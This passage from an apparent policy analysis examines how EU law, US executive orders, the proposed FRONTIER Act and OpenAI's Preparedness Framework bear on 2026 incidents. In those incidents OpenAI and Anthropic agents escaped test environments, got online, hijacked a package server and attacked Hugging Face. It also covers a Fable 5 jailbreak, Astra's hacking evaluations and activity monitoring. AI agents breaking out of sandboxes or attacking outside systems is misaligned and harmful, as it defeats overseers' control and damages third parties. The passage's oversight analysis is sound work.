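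Informal contact may be the quickest route. The guidelines encourage developers to cooperate closely with the AI Office while training a model. A developer that plans to sell in Europe has good reason to listen to an official, even when the official cannot order it to stop training.

### The exclusion for research and testing

These duties and powers depend on whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". In the ordinary sense of these words, OpenAI was doing research and testing in July and had not put its internal research model on sale.

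Other provisions support this narrow reading of the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the exclusion to research aimed at a product, so a company doesn't have to show that its work is pure science. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, also concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts have taken the same view of the 2026 incidents.

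A Commission official gave the site a different interpretation, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The best support is the last sentence of Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Agents that break into a working company's servers are in the real world by any ordinary standard.

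The Act's technical terms fit this interpretation less well. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, the Act does not define "real-world conditions" in general, but it describes testing in such conditions as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval. Nobody planned or approved a trial on Hugging Face. A company also places a model on the market only when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to anyone when they escaped. The official's reading suits the purpose of the law, but a court that kept closely to the definitions might reject it.

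Under the official's test, the duties would also begin late, only after containment has failed and somebody in Europe has felt the effects. That condition might have been met in May, when OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But the duties to assess risks and secure the model would do the most good before the first escape.

Pistillo describes a way the Act could apply without an escape. Article 2(8) excludes work done before a system is put into service, but under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. A developer may therefore trigger the Act by letting its own staff use the system in Europe. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly states that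 an exemption for purely internal use does not cover these models.

OpenAI might answer that its model was for research, since Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow and borrows a test from the EU's regulation on chemicals. That regulation defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of the substance a year, and puts product development in a separate category. By analogy, a small model trained to show how deception arises would be exempt, but one used to improve the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect, because some science is done on a huge scale and research has a much broader meaning in EU data-protection law. Still, a developer whose agents have reached the open internet would find it hard to claim that it worked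 under controlled conditions.

Pistillo interprets the Act as covering an internal model once staff start to use it and probably excluding much of the earlier training and testing, but leaves open exactly how much. OpenAI had made some use of its internal research model by July, because when it stopped the model it announced that it had halted both training and use. Whether this counted as use in the EU is not public.

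The Commission's guidelines seem to apply earlier, since they require risk assessment from the start of pre-training. The notification rule also makes sense only if some duties exist before release, because a company may have to notify before training is complete. Supporters of the narrow reading can reply that these duties concern models intended for the market, and the Commission's FAQ refers to notifying the AI Office about models "to be placed on the EU market". Pistillo likewise distinguishes between whether the Act covers an internal model at all and what a developer must do before releasing a covered model.

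This reply reconciles most of the texts. Oddly, though, it means that a developer that trains a model recklessly could have to answer for the whole run if it then sells the model in Europe, and perhaps for none of it if it keeps the model in-house. The four readings treat the incidents at OpenAI as follows.

| When the duties start | Agents get online during training, May | Attack by the internal research model, July |
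|---|---|---|
| At release (narrow reading) | Not covered | Not covered |
| At internal use in the EU (Pistillo) | Probably not covered | Covered if staff in the EU used the model |
| When the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (the official) | Covered only if there were effects in the EU | Covered |
| At the start of pre-training, for models bound for the EU market (guidelines) | Covered if OpenAI intended to sell the model there | Covered on the same condition |

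The exclusion might matter less than the table suggests, because some of the models involved were not purely internal. A few of OpenAI's agents ran on its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was on the EU market by then, the exclusion for work before release could not apply to it, even on the narrow reading. The same holds for any of Anthropic's models that were already on sale in the EU when they broke into other companies' systems. The companies were testing versions with fewer safeguards, but that makes no difference, since the guidelines treat all versions that a developer derives from one large pre-training run as a single model.

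By that rule, the internal research model might have been on the market in the legal sense. If OpenAI developed it from the same pre-training run as a model it was selling in Europe, the guidelines treat the two as one model. The Commission could find out whether OpenAI did so with a single request for information. But its guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

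### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them on the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express. The officials expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up formally. OpenAI announced its link to the attack a day after finding it, so the Commission can have had about a day's notice at most.

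On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the scientific panel. According to Punto Informatico, she spoke of cases in which agents had escaped control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg. The answer matters because the official's reading depends on effects in Europe.

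Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no proceedings by 5 December, when the Greek news site Newsit covered the plan in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

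Bloomberg's sources described a possible case against the companies, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemptions for research. This case does not require an agent's escape to count as a release. It is strongest for models that were on the EU market or on their way there, because the guidelines require their developers to assess risks throughout development, and weakest for a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

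Timing may cause a second difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission has up to five years to impose a fine, and if the conduct continues, that period starts on the day it ends. But the guidelines provide for fines from 2 August 2026 for developers that are "not fully compliant on that date". The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk assessment or monitoring continued into August.

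Formal proceedings would mainly be a step toward a fine, since the Commission can already request information and evaluate models without opening proceedings. Before it fines a company, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer could then take the case to court. Bloomberg notes that a case could also worsen relations with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

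## Federal review before release and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US government restricted access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models. It put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, which were out of service for nearly three weeks, and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. In both cases officials acted as a model was going on sale or just afterward. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, could apply earlier, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development.

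### The order of 2 June

President Trump had revoked the 2023 reporting order, but by the spring of 2026 his administration was worried about AI models that could hack. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the administration asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had no specific power to block the model, so Anthropic could in theory have refused.

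On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Because this threshold is based on capability, it could cover a small model that hacks well, which a compute threshold would miss. It would not cover a model that was dangerous in some other way.

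The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask officials whether a model under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with officials. The framework is mainly meant to give hospitals, banks and government departments time to repair their systems before attackers could use the model. The order does not provide for officials to inspect the machines on which the developer trains and tests the model.

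Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. A White House official later described the order as barring such requirements, but the text does not limit any power the government has to impose them under other laws, such as those on exports.

### Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable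 5.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 5:21 pm the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, at home or abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that it also threatened civil and criminal penalties.

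The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company pointed out in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The administration gave several reasons. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, so the government could first make sure its own security was strong enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak instead of fixing it or pausing access. According to InfoQ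 (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped the problem would be fixed and Fable back on sale as soon as possible.

The worry about foreign intelligence services was reasonable, but the jailbreak was weak evidence for it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 security specialists signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic had also previously refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell how much this quarrel influenced the decision.

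Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

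These tests concerned what a customer could obtain from the model. Three weeks later, while searching its own records, Anthropic found the run in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package and broken into a security company. Anthropic did not know about the run in June, so it could not have told the government, and testing the classifiers would not have uncovered the run.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

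OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

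OpenAI treated its participation as voluntary but did not want this kind of review to last. It had expected a staggered release, but not government approval of each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, as below the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit in Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working one.

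The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to *Scoop* (2026), a source told Axios on 7 July that the government had given the "green light". OpenAI launched the model two days later. A White House official disputed the term and said that "no such permission is required or granted".

### Dean Ball's case against unwritten rules

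Ball, who had by then served as an AI adviser in the Trump administration, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the tests set up by the June order were voluntary in name but in practice created a system of involuntary approval. His main complaint is that nobody, including the officials who made the decisions, knew what a company had to do to pass. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had few people with frontier experience. Senior officials had fired its new head within days of his appointment, and its staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under an order to stop work.

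Ball sees several drawbacks to delaying or restricting releases. A developer earns back much of what it spent on a model in the first few months, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Investors in data centres are counting on customers worldwide. Safeguards improve when many people use them and expose their mistakes, which can't happen if only a few approved companies have the model. And if only the government and its chosen partners have the best models, power becomes more concentrated. Ball still calls the administration's security concerns legitimate and blames people who had spent the previous year playing them down.

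His description fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Lutnick's letter required approval in advance, with penalties for going ahead without it. That is a licence in the ordinary sense, even though it applied to one company and to foreign users. OpenAI received a request, but it came two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products in an evening, and after a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". A request made in those circumstances can have nearly the same effect as a legal duty.

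Ball also predicted that officials would keep refusing until they had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, since both companies' models were on general sale by 9 July with no published standard. The complaint about secrecy still holds, because another developer could not have learned from these decisions which tests to run or what result would be good enough.

### What was happening at OpenAI during the review

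While officials were reviewing GPT-5.6, other OpenAI models were getting out of their test environment. Agents running on internal research models reached the internet in May and took over the package server in June. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in July. The table combines the dates of the review with those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Review of GPT-5.6 | Inside OpenAI |
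|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI begins showing the model to officials | 26 May: an agent gets online |
| 26 June | Preview opens to about 20 approved companies | Agents take administrator control of the package server |
| 27 June | Preview continues | Monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the tests continue |
| 7 July | Source reports the government's go-ahead | |
| 8 July | | OpenAI has rebuilt the package server; agents are online again |
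| 9 July | Public launch | An agent breaks into an application on Modal, a cloud platform |
| 10–13 July | | Attack on Hugging Face |

The two sequences overlap almost exactly, but the review did not target the model that caused most of the trouble. OpenAI never intended to release its internal research model, so a check before release would never have applied to it. The 30-day period in the June order would not have helped either. It would have begun on 27 May, 30 days before the 26 June preview and the day after an agent got online, but it would have given officials access to GPT-5.6, not the research model.

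A release check on GPT-5.6 could measure its hacking ability and test whether customers could bypass its safeguards. It was less suited to predicting how the model would behave in OpenAI's own tests, which ran without the commercial version's safeguards and let agents pool their discoveries. In July, agents running on Sol reproduced an exploit and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Testing a single copy of the model, alone and with its safeguards on, would probably not have revealed this behavior.

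Officials could still have learned about the escapes by asking, though the June order gives them no right to an answer. OpenAI's experts were in Washington when the alert came on 27 June, and someone at the company had known since May that agents were getting online. The order lets a developer discuss a model still under development, but the officials' subject was a product, and they would have had to ask about the company's test machines.

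This kind of review might also add to the risk. OpenAI runs tests such as ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If the government wants proof of how well each new model can hack, developers have a reason to run more of these tests. More testing means more chances of an escape if nobody checks that the machines are isolated.

China also checks AI services at release. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for sampling the training data and keeping a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering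 it to the public in mainland China, so they would not have applied during the training of ROME, the small agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill starts from the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and adds duties as companies get bigger.

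| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large frontier | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large frontier | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

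The spending tests resemble the company-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. But they apply only to companies that exceed the compute threshold, which officials can raise and can't lower. The law would still not cover a small, dangerous model such as ROME.

Large developers would write and publish a safety framework, as they do in California, but a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. An outside auditor would check every year that the company was following the framework.

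Under the registry, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day if it did. Although this resembles a permit to train, the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete one because the company's safeguards are poor.

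The FRONTIER Act's incident reporting rule drops California's condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury, and the Act's exception for evaluations applies only to deception. Loss of control during ExploitGym would therefore count as an incident. The company would have 72 hours to report, starting when the company "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. It could not delay the deadline by deciding the facts were unimportant.

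Under this rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have led to a report by 30 June. OpenAI could have objected that "loss of control" has no definition, or that the agents were still inside its network. The internet access in May is harder to dispute, but the team that saw it did not tell the leaders responsible for incidents, and the bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. Each day of delay is a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the report was due on 30 June and OpenAI first disclosed the events on 21 July, the maximum would be

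21 × $1 million = $21 million

which is 21 times the most that California could demand for one violation.

### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers, which almost certainly include OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the under secretary. The developers themselves would not need a licence. To get one, a verification organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval.

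The verifier's work expressly covers risks from internal use. The bill has no separate provision for inspecting a training run, but others suggest that the verifier could do so. The verifier must base the frequency of its reports partly on risks from development, and must get timely access to any records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. It could therefore ask to try opening a public website from one of the test machines. It could also decide what to examine, whereas OpenAI had set the questions for METR and Redwood Research. But the right of access applies to the developer and might not extend to an outside firm like the one that built Anthropic's faulty tests.

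The bill is less clear about who pays. It allows the developer to pay the auditor for the annual audit but forbids payment that depends on the result. It says only that the developer "shall retain" a verifier, which suggests that the developer pays, and it leaves the verifier's conflicts of interest to later regulations. With so few very large developers, a verifier that lost one client could lose much of its income.

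The bill offsets this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. However, a verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

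Another design comes from finance. American stockbrokers have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body supervised by a government agency, which writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them. A similar body for AI would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient of several verifiers. It would still depend on fees from a handful of companies, and its rules would determine whether it could act during a training run.

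Verifiers would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard sets no fixed limit on risk, so a developer that expects a model to cure diseases or earn hundreds of billions of dollars could argue for accepting more. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

### After an adverse finding

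An adverse finding by the verifier would not by itself stop a training run. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, and recommends corrections. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do in response, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A developer that ignores these steps faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not directly require the developer to make the corrections, but regulations might.

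The bill has a faster procedure for new information. Suppose it had been fully in force in 2026, and OpenAI's verifier had concluded on 30 June, after reading the incident report, that its last favourable assessment was no longer valid. If everyone had used all the time allowed, these would have been the deadlines.

| Step | Latest date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary | 3 July |
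| Verifier submits its supplemental report | 7 July |
| OpenAI tells the verifier what it will do | 14 July |
| Verifier gives its opinion on OpenAI's plan | 21 July |
| OpenAI submits its response and that opinion to the under secretary | 28 July |

The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July, so the ordinary exchange of letters would have been too slow to help unless OpenAI had acted on the first report. The referral to the secretary would have come a week before the attack.

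### The power to suspend a run

The secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, either after such a referral or on their own initiative. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip both if the danger is too immediate. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

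The secretary could restrict only part of a run. An order could, for example, forbid hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet but let OpenAI continue training. That might be easier to justify than a complete halt, since the company would lose less if the secretary was wrong.

Whether the power could have been used in time depends on the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk almost as California's law does, and OpenAI's lawyers would have pointed out that a hijacked package server was nowhere near a disaster on that scale. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that includes a present risk of a catastrophe that may be far off. A secretary could have argued that agents able to take over a server and get online already posed a foreseeable and material risk of a disastrous cyberattack,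 and that argument would have been much stronger after 13 July.

The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence. Courts could block a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds. This favours safety, but an innocent company could lose several weeks of training if the secretary is wrong.

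Even so, a company would have more protection than Anthropic had in June. An order would have to describe the dangerous conduct and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That answers part of Ball's complaint, though a future secretary could still use export controls by citing espionage.

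### State laws and the bill's progress

In return for federal oversight, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing their own rules on AI developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill targets. A statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office calls the result "a single, clear national standard".

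The bill would replace all three states' narrow definitions of a reportable incident with a wider one and cut California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Laws that apply to everyone would remain in force, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which rests on unfair competition and public nuisance, could probably continue. The bill would displace the parts of Newsom's November plans that cover independent testing and reporting, but a state power to order a shutdown might survive because it is not among the subjects the bill lists.

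The main loss would be time, because SB 53 is in force now, while most federal duties would begin a year after enactment and the verifiers' work would begin later still. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so that duty might not apply until the summer of 2028. The bill does not delay its ban on state rules or otherwise keep state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

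The House referred the bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee the day Obernolte introduced it. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action.

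## What evaluations can judge: OpenAI's Astra and company safety frameworks

The FRONTIER Act would let an official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Under the laws now in force, a developer largely writes its own framework, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough to continue. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it found that its unreleased model Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help. The company paused part of its work on the model, added safeguards, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

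### How a framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, OpenAI defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

This difference left a gap in July. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, so the framework's requirements for the model applied mainly to its release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during internal tests.

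The thresholds are descriptions in words. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from nothing more than a general goal.

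The company then has to turn such descriptions into tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a biological test of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. An expert at the 80th percentile gets about 31% of them right, so OpenAI uses 31% as an "indicative threshold" for High. Astra scored 56%. It passed the threshold on three of four such tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High.

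Scoring choices can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Another of the four tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory know-how and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, partly because it refused many questions. If refusals count as correct answers, it scored 90%. OpenAI cautiously used the higher figure, since a model that refuses a question may well know the answer. A less cautious company could report 63% and conclude that its model was below the threshold.

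OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Outside organisations tested Astra before its release, but the framework gave none of them a veto.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It announced this the next day and began to restrict work on the model, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Acting before the rating was confirmed made sense because a model that might be able to break out of its test environment is already dangerous during the assessment.

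The automated tests were of limited help. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but it may have learned some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then attacked with a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than Sol did, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

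OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox, though the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

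Outside results were more mixed. Irregular, the firm behind Anthropic's faulty tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on "hard" challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any "elite" ones. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

So the rating depended on how OpenAI read its own definition. Its experts had shown that Astra could attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but whether that amounts to "many" critical systems is debatable. OpenAI chose the reading that brought stricter duties, though a company that wanted to avoid them could have cited Irregular's results and kept the model at High.

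### What OpenAI paused and what it added

Two sets of restrictions overlapped that summer, one prompted by the attack on Hugging Face and the other by Astra's test results. The table draws on the August announcement and on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the attack on Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet; paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra, for two weeks |
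| 7 August | Paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller Astra jobs |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

Before a job could resume, OpenAI had to move it to better-isolated machines. The new network controls should prevent an agent from reaching the internet or other internal networks just by taking over one service. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Both changes address the weakness that agents had exploited in the package server.

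OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra and restricted access to them. It also began requiring behavioural tests before staff could use the model, followed by a period of limited use. It now monitors all training and evaluation in which Astra uses tools, as well as everyday internal use. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated reviewers, which can alert staff.

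OpenAI says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. If 50,000 chips are generating a model's attempts at its training tasks, monitoring takes the equivalent of another 10,000. The company gives no dollar figure for the whole effort but refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The framework caused only some of these changes. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The framework therefore affected a run in progress, and no law in force would have required the same. But the two-week halt in reinforcement learning began as a response to the attack. The new monitoring also applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, so the company now requires more during training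 than its framework did. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, said OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner after the attack, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI later said the two-week halt included some training for Astra, which answers only part of his criticism. Some Astra work was still running without the stricter controls on 7 August, more than two weeks after OpenAI had learned what its agents had done.

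The people who decided when to resume also had a product to sell. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) quotes Altman's post from the day of the announcement, which said that OpenAI needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long!" The release came 27 days later. OpenAI may well have done all the necessary work by then, but no law required anyone outside the company to agree before the large run restarted.

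### The British test in December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the most demanding outside check of Astra's hacking ability on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a company that does sensitive research. Unlike in its earlier simulations, AISI did not plant a way in. It told the models to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password and gave them no hints.

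Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

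Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security staff to respond to an attack. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The results therefore don't show that Astra could get into a well-guarded company from the internet.

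They do closely match the second condition for Critical, a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI considers them to support OpenAI's rating of both models. OpenAI's cautious reading of its definition looks right in hindsight. But this confirmation came three months after the release, and it concerned what Astra can do. An inspector checking whether OpenAI's August training runs were safe would have learned little from it about the machines they ran on.

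### Why a passed test does not make a run safe

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. To show that a model will not do something takes far more evidence, and the evidence covers only the conditions of the test. Suppose a company runs 300 copies of a model in a test environment and none tries to escape. A standard rule of thumb in statistics puts the highest plausible rate (with 95% confidence) at about 3 divided by the number of trials:

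3 ÷ 300 = 1%

About 1,200 OpenAI agents used the main message board in July. At a rate of 1%, 12 of them would try to escape. Even if the true rate were only one in a thousand, the chance of at least one attempt would be

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

The company would need about 3,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above one in a thousand. That calculation treats the agents as independent, but OpenAI's were not, because an agent that had found a way out could tell the others.

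A test also measures the model as it was on one day, while training keeps changing it. OpenAI's August tests showed what Astra could do by then, but the model may have reached that level earlier, when the company was still treating it like a High model. More frequent tests shorten the delay between a model gaining a capability and the company detecting it, but can't remove it.

Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. Time and money matter a great deal here. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens and cost $168, and its fastest cost about $50. At the same price per token, the fastest run used about

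73 million × 50 ÷ 168 ≈ 22 million tokens

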